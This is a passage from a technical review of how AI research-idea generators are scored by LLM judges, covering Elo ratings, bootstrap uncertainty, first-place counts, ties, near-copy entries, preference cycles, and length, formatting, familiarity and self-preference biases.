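Averaging the scores instead of the ratings avoids this problem. The average score of 70.8% corresponds to a gap of 154 points instead of 216, and the 61.5% under Claude corresponds to 81 instead of 140. InsightAgents still leads under both judges, but by less. One argument for averaging ratings is that going from 95% to 99% cuts losses by four fifths, which may be a real achievement. But readers will probably assume that an equal-weight average counts every verdict equally, and only the average score does that.

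With only two entrants, a rating adds nothing to the score. *Chain of Ideas* reports its tests of reduced versions as scores, with two points for a win and one for a tie over 50 matches. The version without the chain of papers scored 42.4 out of a possible 100, averaged over the criteria, where 50 would mean no difference.

### Ratings depend on who else took part

A weak entrant raises the other methods' ratings, as probably happened in the SciAtlas test. If Ma and colleagues had left out Chain of Ideas, the weakest entrant, and the rating gaps between the other methods had stayed the same, InsightAgents' average rating under GPT-5.6 Sol would have been 1,205 instead of 1,288. A developer could raise a system's rating by adding weak baselines.

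A rating means little outside its tournament, as ResearchAgent's ratings show. It had 995 points in the 2024 tournament and 888 in the 2026 tournament. On the *Ideation Arena* leaderboard, it had 839 with GPT-4o and 911 with DeepSeek V3.2. Only the last two ratings are comparable, because they come from the same set of votes, and they suggest that ResearchAgent did better with the newer model.

The gap between two systems' Elo ratings is easier to compare across papers than the ratings themselves, because it does not change when the organisers add the same constant to every rating. But the gap still depends on the judge, the prompt, how the tournament handles ties and the form in which each system submits its proposals. To compare systems across papers, researchers need to run them in the same tournament or give both tournaments a common reference point.

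### Anchoring ratings to published papers

*LigBench*, which rates ideas against existing papers, provides such a reference point. Its database contains 11,164 papers, including rejected ones, submitted to three machine-learning conferences: ICLR 2024, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024. Each paper has reviewers' scores for overall rating, contribution and soundness, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 5. They shifted the scores so that all three conferences have the same average. For example, the average rating was 2.74 at ICLR 2024 and 2.83 overall, so they added 0.09 to the rating of every ICLR 2024 paper. The adjustment assumes that the conferences received equally good papers on average.

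To score a new idea, the system goes through these steps:

1. An LLM reduces the idea to its main target, core breakthrough, methods and experimental design. The papers are in the same form, which removes some differences in style and length.
2. The LLM gives the idea a provisional score after seeing three scored papers as examples.
3. The system retrieves similar papers, and the LLM compares the idea with one of them at a time.
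4. After each comparison, an Elo update changes the idea's score, while the paper's score stays fixed.
5. The process ends when the score hardly changes any more.

The update has the same form as in chess, but with 1.5 in place of 400, so an idea with a one-point lead on the five-point scale has an expected score of 82%. *K* starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 5% with each comparison. If an idea with a provisional rating of 2.5 is first compared with a paper rated 3.0, its expected score is 32%, so a win raises its rating to about 2.84 and a loss lowers it to about 2.34. On average, the rating settles after about 22 comparisons.

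A score can stabilize at the wrong value, because the steps shrink whether or not the score is right. The algorithm also passes the score through a function that keeps it between 0 and 5. This function hardly affects scores near the middle, but it lowers a score of 4.0 by 0.16 after every comparison, even if the verdict was exactly as expected. Very good ideas may therefore score too low.

In a test with known scores, the average error was 0.25 points. That is large for a single idea, because in a sample of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2025, accepted papers were rated only 0.5 points higher on average than rejected ones (2.55 versus 2.04). Averaging over many ideas reduces the random part of the error.

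The method also needs a good judge. On 269 pairs of similar papers, GPT-5 picked the one with the higher overall rating in 82.0% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in 54.9%, little better than guessing. GPT-5 erred mostly on pairs with nearly equal scores. When doctoral-level AI researchers compared 100 pairs of ideas, the LLM agreed with them on 71% of pairs for overall rating, 79% for contribution and 73% for soundness.

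The researchers then scored 110 generated ideas from each of several systems:

| System | Rating | Contribution | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted directly | 3.97 | 3.39 | 3.02 |
| GPT-5, prompted directly | 3.69 | 3.21 | 2.87 |
| Chain of Ideas, running on GPT-5 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 0.67 | 0.51 | 1.26 |

Unlike either tournament, the comparison with GPT-5 includes a baseline that asks the underlying model for an idea without retrieving any papers. This baseline beat Chain of Ideas on all three qualities. *LigBench* also scores novelty, but that score is not an Elo rating because it is based mostly on an idea's similarity to existing papers.

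The generated ideas also scored much higher than the accepted NeurIPS papers. With scores of 3.69 and 2.55, a typical GPT-5 idea should beat a typical accepted paper about 85% of the time. GPT-5 may produce better ideas than the average accepted paper, or the judge may favour the way an LLM describes an idea, or ambitious plans that nobody has had to carry out. Published papers give the scale a fixed reference point, but they do not remove a bias that affects all generated ideas in the same way.

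Anchoring makes results easier to reuse. A new system can be scored without rerunning earlier comparisons, and its scores remain comparable with earlier ones as long as the judge and prompt stay the same. The choice of papers seems to matter little, since using papers from only one of the three conferences changed the scores by at most 4.1%.

*LigBench*'s criticism that *Chain of Ideas* compares generated ideas only with each other is not quite fair, because the 2024 tournament included Real Paper, a set of ideas taken from published papers. If later tournaments had reused those texts and topics with the same judge and prompt, their ratings could have been placed on one scale. The 2026 tournament had no human baseline, so its ratings show only how four automated systems compare with each other.

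### Why whole topics are the unit of uncertainty

A tournament on different topics would have given somewhat different scores. Ma and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which simulates new tournaments from the old one. A program draws 100 topics at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For InsightAgents' average score against AI Scientist-v2, the interval is 67.6% to 73.8% under GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.0% to 64.9% under Claude Opus 4.8.

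The program draws whole topics because the verdicts on one topic are not independent. The judge reads the same two proposals in both orders and answers five questions each time, so one weak proposal can cause ten losses. If the 1,000 verdicts behind each average were independent, the intervals would extend about 2.4 points in each direction. They actually extend 3.1 points under GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.5 under Claude Opus 4.8, so the 1,000 verdicts give about as much precision as 600 independent ones under the first judge and 460 under the second.

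On a single criterion, the judge usually gives the same verdict in both orders, so 200 verdicts contain little more information than 100. The next table estimates the smallest lead distinguishable from a draw when two methods are compared directly. The estimates for one criterion assume that the verdicts in both orders always agree. The estimates for the average of five criteria are scaled from the 2026 tournament's intervals, so they are slightly optimistic for close contests.

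| Topics | One criterion: score | One criterion: Elo gap | Average of five: score | Average of five: Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 99 | 54–55% | 31–34 |
| 100 | 60% | 69 | 53–54% | 22–24 |
| 400 | 55% | 34 | 52% | 11–12 |

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many topics. In a round-robin, results against shared opponents also help separate two methods, so the real thresholds for a rating gap are somewhat lower.

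By this standard, Chain of Ideas' 108-point lead under GPT-4o is well beyond what chance would produce over 50 topics. The 33-point lead in the later test of SciAtlas feedback, also on 50 topics, is borderline. The 8-point gap between Real Paper and Chain of Ideas is too small to show a difference, and confirming a lead of that size would take 700 to 900 topics.

The 56-point lead in the human evaluation is harder to assess because *Chain of Ideas* gives no intervals, and the human ratings on novelty and feasibility were almost perfectly correlated. If each person's answers on all five criteria always agreed, averaging them would be no more precise than using one criterion, and with 50 topics the lead would need to be about 99 points.

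Small human studies generally have wide intervals. *Ideation Arena* ran pilots in biology and physics, each with four experts who made about 50 comparisons apiece. In biology, GPT-5.1 had a rating of 1,238 (interval 1,124 to 1,367), and AI-Researcher, a research agent running on DeepSeek V3.2, had a rating of 1,166 (interval 1,054 to 1,286). The overlap does not prove that the two are equally good, because both ratings come from the same votes and their errors are related. A better test is to calculate the difference between their ratings in every resample and check how often it changes sign.

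Votes by the same expert are not independent either. *Ideation Arena* tested this by recalculating its main leaderboard 200 times, each time with a random half of the annotators, and found an average correlation of 0.98 with the original ranking. But the leaderboard spans more than 600 points, so considerable noise would leave its overall order largely unchanged, though neighbouring systems could still swap places.

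Resampling topics accounts for chance in which topics the organisers drew and how well each system wrote on them, but not for the choice of judge, which affects every topic. In the online setting, the two judges' scores for InsightAgents against AI Scientist-v2 are 9.3 points apart, and their intervals do not overlap. Adding topics would narrow each interval but would not bring the judges' scores closer together.

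## Counting first places, and what happens when preferences form a cycle

A *rank-1 count* is the number of times a method comes first. It is a simpler summary of a tournament than an Elo rating. Researchers can count over topics, in which case a method with the best proposal on 60 of 100 topics scores 60. They can also count over *cells* (combinations of criterion, judge and setting), crediting each cell to its highest-rated method.

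### First places by topic

*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) reports how many topics were won by IdeaSpark, a system that generates ideas using patterns from accepted and rejected conference papers. On each of 100 topics, an LLM judge ranked IdeaSpark's idea and three others from best to worst. It did this three times with reshuffled labels, and the system with the best average rank won the topic. A first place earned 4 points and a last place earned 1.

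| System | Topics won | Mean score | Share of rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaSpark, running on Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 | 3.87 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a generic ideation procedure | 6 | 2.57 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single prompt | 6 | 2.56 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5, single prompt | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

The last column follows from the mean score, because each point above 1 means one more rival beaten. IdeaSpark led by a wide margin in first places, but the count is a poor measure of how the other three compare. GPT-5.5 won only six fewer topics than either of the other Opus entries, but it came last in all 300 rankings, while they beat about half of their rivals.

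One way to pick the winner of a round-robin on each topic is to require that a proposal beat every rival, with more wins than losses over the two presentation orders. In the direct scores that Ma and colleagues published for the online setting, GPT-5.6 Sol gave InsightAgents 89%, 97.5% and 98.5% against its three rivals on novelty, so it dropped 22, 5 and 3 points out of 200 each. InsightAgents lost at least one point each time it failed to beat a rival on a topic. Under this rule, it therefore failed on at most 30 topics and won at least 70 of the 100.

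On feasibility, InsightAgents scored 52 of 200 points against AI Scientist-v2. Beating a rival on a topic takes at least 1.5 of the 2 points, so InsightAgents won at most 34 topics.

### Ties for first place

The definition of a win in *ResearchStudio-Idea* does not cover ties, and other papers handle them in different ways. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares research agents by their scores on set tasks, gives tied entries the average of the ranks they span. Two agents that tie for first each get rank 1.5, so neither comes first. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, an agent's rank is one plus the number of rivals with a strictly higher rating, so all joint leaders come first. *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (2026) has reviewers rank seven proposals without ties.

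The choice can change the winner. Suppose that over ten topics, X comes first alone on three, Y comes first alone on four, and X and Z tie for first on the other three.

| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only outright wins | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Count every joint winner | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Split the point between joint winners | 4.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

Splitting the point is the most neutral rule, because every topic then counts once. The rule would matter in the human evaluation by Ma and colleagues, where one annotator often called ties.

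### First places by cell

Ma and colleagues published ratings for 20 cells, one for each combination of five criteria, two judges and two settings. InsightAgents has the highest rating in 14. AI Scientist-v2 has the highest in the other six, which are all four feasibility cells and the two clarity cells judged by Claude Opus 4.8. The narrowest of the 20 leads is 72 points, which is about the smallest lead distinguishable from a draw with 100 topics, so chance probably decided few of them.

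However, 14 to 6 is weaker evidence than 14 wins in 20 separate matches, because the online and offline settings are not independent. The online cells alone give 7 to 3, and the offline cells only repeat that result.

Like the average rating, the count depends on how finely the organisers divide the criteria. If they had merged novelty, significance and expected effectiveness into one criterion, and InsightAgents had still led on it, the count would have been tied at 6 to 6.

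ResearchAgent and Chain of Ideas both have no first places, although ResearchAgent has the higher rating of the two in 15 of the 20 cells. ResearchAgent also rates higher than AI Scientist-v2 on significance in all four combinations of judge and setting, by 1 to 46 points.

### When the count and the pairwise record disagree

A method can have the most first places and still lose to every rival. Suppose a judge ranks methods A, B and C on ten topics as follows:

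| Number of topics | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

A beats B on only the first four topics, so it loses to B 4–6. It also loses to C 4–6, and B beats C 7–3. The next table shows the totals, with ratings from a Bradley–Terry fit.

| Method | First places | Last places | Pairwise wins (of 20) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 8 | 952 |
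| B | 3 | 0 | 13 | 1,072 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 9 | 976 |

Which summary is more useful depends on how the methods will be used. A laboratory that can run all three on every topic and pursue only the best proposal should look at first places. It would miss the best proposal on four topics if it dropped A, and on three if it dropped either B or C. A researcher who wants to use just one method should look at the pairwise record and choose B, because A produces the worst proposal on six topics and B never does.

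### Near-copies split the first places

Now suppose a developer also enters A2, a slightly altered version of A whose proposals always rank directly above or below A's. If each version is the better one on half of the topics, A and A2 get two first places each, while B and C keep their three. A drops from first to joint last even though its proposals have not changed. Its direct scores against B and C are still 4–6.

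In voting theory, A and A2 are *clones*. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines a group of candidates as clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them, a definition that goes back to a 1987 paper by Tideman. Counting first places is not independent of clones. Under a voting rule that is, adding a clone can change which member of the group wins, but not whether the group wins or which outsider does.

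Clones can also change the order when organisers add up pairwise wins. In the original example, C leads A by 9 wins to 8. With two clones of B added, A leads C by 16 wins to 15, out of 40 comparisons each, because A does better than C against B. Only the direct scores, such as C's 6–4 win over A, stay the same.

Real near-copies split the vote less neatly. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges choose among three chatbot answers. Across all prompts pooled together, a near-copy took its votes mostly from the one it resembled, but the odds shifted by only about 10%. Within individual prompts, the shift was even smaller, and it was clear for only two of the four judges.

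A developer may benefit from entering copies of a model if the ranking is noisy, because each copy is another chance to rank high by luck. In simulations based on chatbot leaderboards, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) found that one extra copy could improve a developer's best position by around eight places on average for some models.

Ma and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the online and offline versions of InsightAgents in separate tournaments. In a joint tournament with ten cells, the two versions would probably have shared seven first places and AI Scientist-v2 would have kept three. If the two versions had split their seven 4–3, the one with three would have tied with AI Scientist-v2.

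### Cycles

Pairwise verdicts are *non-transitive* when no ranking is consistent with all of them. For example, they may form a cycle, in which method A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose each win is by 70 comparisons to 30. Each method then has 100 wins out of 200, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three a rating of 1,000 and predicts a 50% score for every pair. The ratings would be the same if the judge had tossed a coin each time. No method can be placed first either, because each loses to one of the others.

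Methods can form a cycle even when the judge is consistent, because they can have different strengths on different topics. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters, which works equally well with three topics. The judge ranks the methods A, B, C on one topic, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on the third. Each ranking is coherent, but A beats B on two of the three topics, B beats C on two and C beats A on two.

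A cycle among three proposals on one topic and one criterion is more worrying. It may come from random error, but *Voting with the Graph* (2025) notes that genuine cycles can also occur when texts excel in different respects. For instance, a judge assessing feasibility might compare one pair mainly on cost and another mainly on access to data. Repeating the comparisons would help distinguish genuine cycles from random error, which should not keep producing the same cycle.

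No cycle affects the 20 first places in the 2026 tournament. InsightAgents came first in 14 cells, scoring at least 72.5% against every rival. AI Scientist-v2 came first in the other six, where it scored between 61.5% and 84% against InsightAgents, and its ratings imply a score above 70% against each of the remaining systems. These scores are totals over 100 topics, so there may still be cycles on individual topics.

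### How often judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured non-transitivity on answers to about 800 everyday instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-3.5 Turbo compared three chatbots' answers in pairs, twice in each order. The researchers averaged the judge's probability of preferring each answer and treated anything between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. The table shows the percentage of instructions with non-transitive results, with and without this tie band.

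| Gaps between the three chatbots | GPT-4 Turbo, tie band | GPT-4 Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5 Turbo, tie band | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Large, then small | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Small, then large | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Both small | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

With GPT-4 Turbo, contradictions were most common when all three chatbots were close in quality. Most of the cases in the tie-band columns are not full cycles. They include what *TrustJudge* (2025) calls inequality inconsistency, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A does not tie with C. This need not be a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Without the tie band, at most 2.86% of instructions were non-transitive, while coin tosses would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

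GPT-3.5 Turbo's position bias was so strong that averaging the two orders usually gave a result near 50%, so its low figures without the tie band are not a sign of good judgment. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases then determined its preferences. A judge that always prefers the longer text, for example, never produces a cycle among texts of different lengths.

Position bias also accounts for most of GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitive preferences. Among the three closest chatbots, its preferences for all three pairs stayed the same in both orders on 217 instructions, and they were non-transitive on only one of these. On the remaining instructions, they were non-transitive about 11% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders instead of a random order reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% for GPT-4 Turbo but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

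Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before answering made its preferences more stable when the order changed, but raised non-transitive cases from 68 to 153. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more non-transitivity and higher accuracy with step-by-step reasoning. Both proposal tournaments ask for reasons first and allow ties. When Xu and colleagues added a tie option to the reasoning prompt, non-transitive cases fell from 153 to 144 with the tie band, but rose from 47 to 92 without it.

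These contradictions mostly disappeared in the averages. Among 20 chatbots, Xu and colleagues found no cycle in the overall win rates when they used both orders and two calls per order. With one call in a random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Even without a cycle, the win rates did not fit one ranking perfectly. When the researchers ranked the chatbots by their scores against a single baseline, using each of the 20 in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position throughout. A round-robin with Bradley–Terry ratings matched human votes better than the usual fixed baseline, with a Spearman correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0% after correcting for length. Part of the gain may come from having many more comparisons per chatbot.

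None of these studies judged research proposals, but their results suggest that cycles are most likely among proposals of similar quality, where first place is also hardest to decide.

### What to report beside the count

The most useful addition is the direct score for every pair of methods, because it reveals cycles and does not change when someone enters a near-copy of a method. Ma and colleagues published these scores for only three of the six pairs, those between InsightAgents and its rivals. Direct scores are especially important for versions of the same system. In 1.8 million human votes on chatbots, Bakshi and colleagues found that results between related models were more one-sided than their ratings implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the 8B version in 64.7% of decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

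Organisers should also give a total that uses every verdict, such as the average score or wins minus losses. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a round-robin that ranks candidate translations by wins minus losses in both orders, and traces this kind of voting to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings. In the ten-topic example, B has +6, C has −2 and A has −4, so A has the lowest total despite its four first places.

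A report that counts first places across topics should also state its tie rule and how many topics had no outright winner. If a judge picked winners at random among four proposals, no proposal would beat all three others on about half of the topics. A share of topics without an outright winner near 50% would therefore be a reason to distrust the count.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend reporting the coefficient of consistency ζ, which the statisticians Kendall and Smith devised to measure a judge's reliability. It is one minus the number of three-way cycles divided by the largest possible number. With four proposals and no ties, there can be at most two cycles, and the number of wins per proposal determines the coefficient:

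| Wins of the four proposals | Cycles | ζ | Outright winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | No |

A coefficient ζ of 0.5 can mean a cycle among the lower-ranked ideas, which still leaves an outright winner, or a cycle among the top ideas, which leaves none. Organisers therefore need to report the number of topics without an outright winner even if they also report ζ.

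A judge can also be consistent within one run and still give a different ranking in the next. Pokharel and colleagues tested three small open models on prioritizing homeless households or emergency patients. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs on all four, but it had the most cycles on three. Repeating a tournament on a sample of its topics would show whether the same methods come first again.

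## Length, style and kinship between judge and author

Length, formatting and resemblance to the judge's own writing can influence a verdict whichever idea is presented first. A judge that rewards them can produce the same wrong ranking every time the tournament runs.

### How often the longer proposal wins

*Ideation Arena* reports how often experts and LLM judges chose the longer of two proposals. The analysis covers only pairs of systems rated within 100 points of each other, to keep differences in quality small.

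| Criterion | Experts chose the longer (%) | LLM judges chose the longer (%) | Correlation of length-adjusted and original expert rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 55.8 | 58.9 | 0.84 |
| Novelty | 52.8 | 58.8 | 0.85 |
| Feasibility | 56.5 | 50.9 | 0.79 |
| Significance | 55.6 | 62.0 | 0.88 |
| Specificity | 58.7 | 58.1 | 0.75 |

On novelty and significance, the judges chose the longer proposal about six percentage points more often than the experts did, but on feasibility the judges chose it less often. The judges' figures leave out ties and the experts' figures may not, so these differences are approximate.

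The last column comes from a second analysis, which adds length to the Bradley–Terry model of the experts' votes:

P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(*s*_i − *s*_j + β(log *L*_i − log *L*_j))

Here *s* is a system's strength, *L* is the number of characters in its proposal, and β measures how much extra length helps. Because of the logarithm, doubling the length has the same effect on a short proposal as on a long one. For example, if a proposal won 55.8% of the time against an equally strong rival half its length, β would be about 0.34 and doubling the length would add 40 Elo points.

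The adjusted strengths estimate how the systems would rank if they all wrote equally long proposals. With 24 systems, a correlation of 0.84 means a system typically moves about four places. Recalculating the ranking with a random half of the experts typically moves a system between one and two places, so length matters more to this leaderboard than which experts voted.

But the adjustment probably removes some real quality too. Specificity requires concrete detail, such as loss functions and evaluation metrics, which takes up space. Experts favoured longer proposals most on this criterion, and the ranking on it also changed most after the adjustment.

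### When length identifies the method

The 2026 tournament seems to show the opposite. Ma and colleagues found that the longer proposal won only 18.1% to 46.5% of the decided comparisons, depending on the criterion, judge and setting. They saw no clear evidence that the judges preferred longer proposals.

In that tournament, however, a proposal's length was almost enough to tell which method wrote it. ResearchAgent averaged 3,274 words and Chain of Ideas 2,175, while InsightAgents averaged about 1,300 and AI Scientist-v2 931. The two methods that wrote the most had the lowest ratings. The next table predicts how often the longer proposal should win based only on which methods are compared, assuming that the method with the higher average length always writes the longer proposal. It covers GPT-5.6 Sol in the online setting and uses the published direct scores for three pairs of methods and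 the Elo ratings for the other three.

| Criterion | Longer proposal wins, predicted from the methods (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 30.3 | 30.4 |
| Significance | 43.6 | 43.8 |
| Feasibility | 18.8 | 21.1 |
| Clarity | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Expected effectiveness | 42.2 | 42.4 |

The predictions are almost exact, so the pooled percentages provide hardly any evidence about the effect of length itself. The percentages would look the same if the judge ignored length and found the proposals from ResearchAgent and Chain of Ideas weaker, or if it penalised those proposals for being too long.

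A comparison within one pair of methods is more informative. For each of the 100 topics, Ma and colleagues calculated the difference in word count between the InsightAgents and AI Scientist-v2 proposals, then correlated these differences with InsightAgents' average scores. The correlations were between 0.06 and 0.21, so length differences account for at most about 4% of the variation in scores. A strong length bias between these two methods is therefore unlikely, but the correlations don't isolate the effect of length, because a topic that gives InsightAgents more material to work with could lead to a proposal that is both longer and better.

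### Separating length from content

A test for length bias would have to change a proposal's length without changing its content. A researcher could pad an existing proposal with restatements, have experts confirm that the padding adds nothing, and ask the judge to compare the two versions, which should tie. A third version, with the same number of extra words but real detail about the experiment, would show whether the judge can distinguish padding from substance. Rerunning the original proposal's tournament matches with the padded version in its place would show how many verdicts length alone can change.

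*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran a test of this kind on chatbot answers. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Another 50 pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so it is 0 for an unbiased judge and 1 for a judge that always picks the longer or formatted answer.

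The last column of the table gives the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on ordinary pairs of chatbot answers. It comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested the same five models among 21 judges.

| Judge | Bias towards the padded answer | Bias towards markdown | Correlation of length and verdict, ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
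| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.004 |

Three of the judges clearly preferred the padded answers. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer more often, but only by a net six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. In 25 further pairs, the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, and each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

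Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges and concluded that length bias was small under their prompt. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement. But a judge that prefers longer answers can still show a correlation near zero if those answers are worse in other ways. The low percentages in the 2026 tournament could be misleading for the same reason. Nobody appears to have published the padding test on research proposals.

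### Formatting and formal detail

Formatting had a larger effect than padding in Soumik's study. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content. Readability alone does not explain this preference. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

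Ma and colleagues tell their judges to ignore formatting. They cite *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025), by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, which argues that LLM judges of chatbots prioritize style over factual accuracy. The 2024 tournament went further and gave all entrants a common output format. If GPT-4o judged proposals as it judged the answers in Soumik's test, it needed this protection less than most judges would have. The 2026 tournament had no common format, and neither of its judges was in Soumik's test.

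A common format removes differences in headings and layout, but it leaves tone, vocabulary and the amount of technical notation unchanged. Notation is a difficult case because it can be both style and substance. The highly ranked proposals in *Ideation Arena* contained formulas, algorithms and step-by-step derivations. One by GPT-5.1, for example, describes a way to add new facts to a language model without erasing old ones. Its training objective has separate terms for facts, inverse relations and symmetry. An LLM can write such an objective in seconds, but it is hard to know whether the terms work together without an experiment. *Ideation Arena* notes that formal depth considerably influences reviewers when nothing outside the text can verify an idea.

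Organisers could also have one model rewrite every proposal and run the tournament on both the original and rewritten texts. If a method's lead shrinks after rewriting, either its style had helped it or the rewrite dropped something important. Experts could read a sample of the pairs whose verdict changed to find out which.

### A preference for familiar ideas

Rewriting cannot remove a preference for ideas that resemble what the judge already knows. The best evidence for this preference comes from finished papers. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini compare randomly chosen pairs of papers submitted to AI conferences, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts to rank the papers. They compared the top-ranked papers with those that human reviewers had placed in the same category, such as papers selected for a talk.

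The papers GPT-4o mini preferred were less novel in topic than the ones people preferred. The researchers converted each abstract into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance to the most similar abstract at the same conference. This distance was smaller for the model's choices. The difference was statistically significant at three conferences, but not at two others with smaller samples.

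The model's choices were also concentrated in fewer institutions. At ICLR 2023, ten institutions accounted for 43.8% of its top papers, compared with 27.0% of the reviewers' choices. At ICLR 2024, the figures were 37.2% and 26.7%. The software extracted each paper's title, abstract, captions and main text, so the judge probably favoured well-known institutions without seeing affiliations. It may have recognised papers from its training data, or preferred the kind of research that large laboratories do.

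GPT-4o mini also accepted far fewer papers on learning theory than human reviewers did (12% versus 50%) and more on robotics (56% versus 32%). This preference between fields matters less in a tournament where the judge only compares proposals on the same topic, but a preference for well-explored ideas within a topic would penalise a method for producing novel ideas, which the novelty criterion is supposed to reward.

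Familiarity may also have influenced the test of InsightAgents without its literature search. Claude Opus 4.8 gave that version an average score of 49.5% against the full system, so by this measure the search added almost nothing. Ma and colleagues describe the ideas produced without the search as poorly grounded and partly favoured for their familiarity. If they are right, the tournament undervalues methods that build on recent papers. However, the test covered only 30 topics, and the version without the search scored lower on novelty (43.3%).

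### Self-preference and how to measure it

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or a related model more than the text's quality justifies. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng documented it in news summaries in 2024, and found that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that this is only a correlation. A model may write in a certain style and reward it because it considers that style good, in which case it prefers the style rather than itself.

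Bias is hard to separate from quality, because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of the self-preference of stronger models coincided with better performance. Harmful self-preference, where a judge chose its own wrong answer, occurred mainly on tasks the judge did badly.

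These cases have an innocent explanation too. A judge that cannot solve a problem may not be able to tell which answer is right, and will sometimes pick its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this in three steps:

1. They selected cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own.
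2. They replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference, and measured the probability again.
3. They subtracted the second probability from the first, which leaves the part that depends on authorship.

After this correction, only about half of the earlier findings they retested remained statistically significant. The results for the Qwen 2.5 models on open-ended instructions show what changed:

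| Judge size (parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest judge chose almost at random, which makes it look the most biased in the middle column. Larger judges chose their own worse answer less often, but a larger share of those votes depended on authorship. All of these judges are far smaller than the ones in the 2026 tournament, so the trend is a reason to test frontier judges but doesn't show how biased they are. The correction is especially relevant to research proposals because they are hard to judge, so a simple count of how often a judge prefers its own proposals against the experts' opinion would include many mistakes unrelated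 to authorship.

### Favouring a related model

A judge can also favour models from its own family, as when a GPT judge favours another GPT model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in the scores given by GPT and Claude judges, but not in those given by Llama and Mistral judges.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured whether judges favor answers from their own model family. Judges from four open-model families compared pairs of answers by models from all four, in both orders, and no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge appeared to favor its family, giving Qwen answers 62.0% of the available points, 16 percentage points more than it gave the other families on average. The Yi judge did not appear to favor its family, giving Yi answers 49.7%, slightly less than it gave the others.

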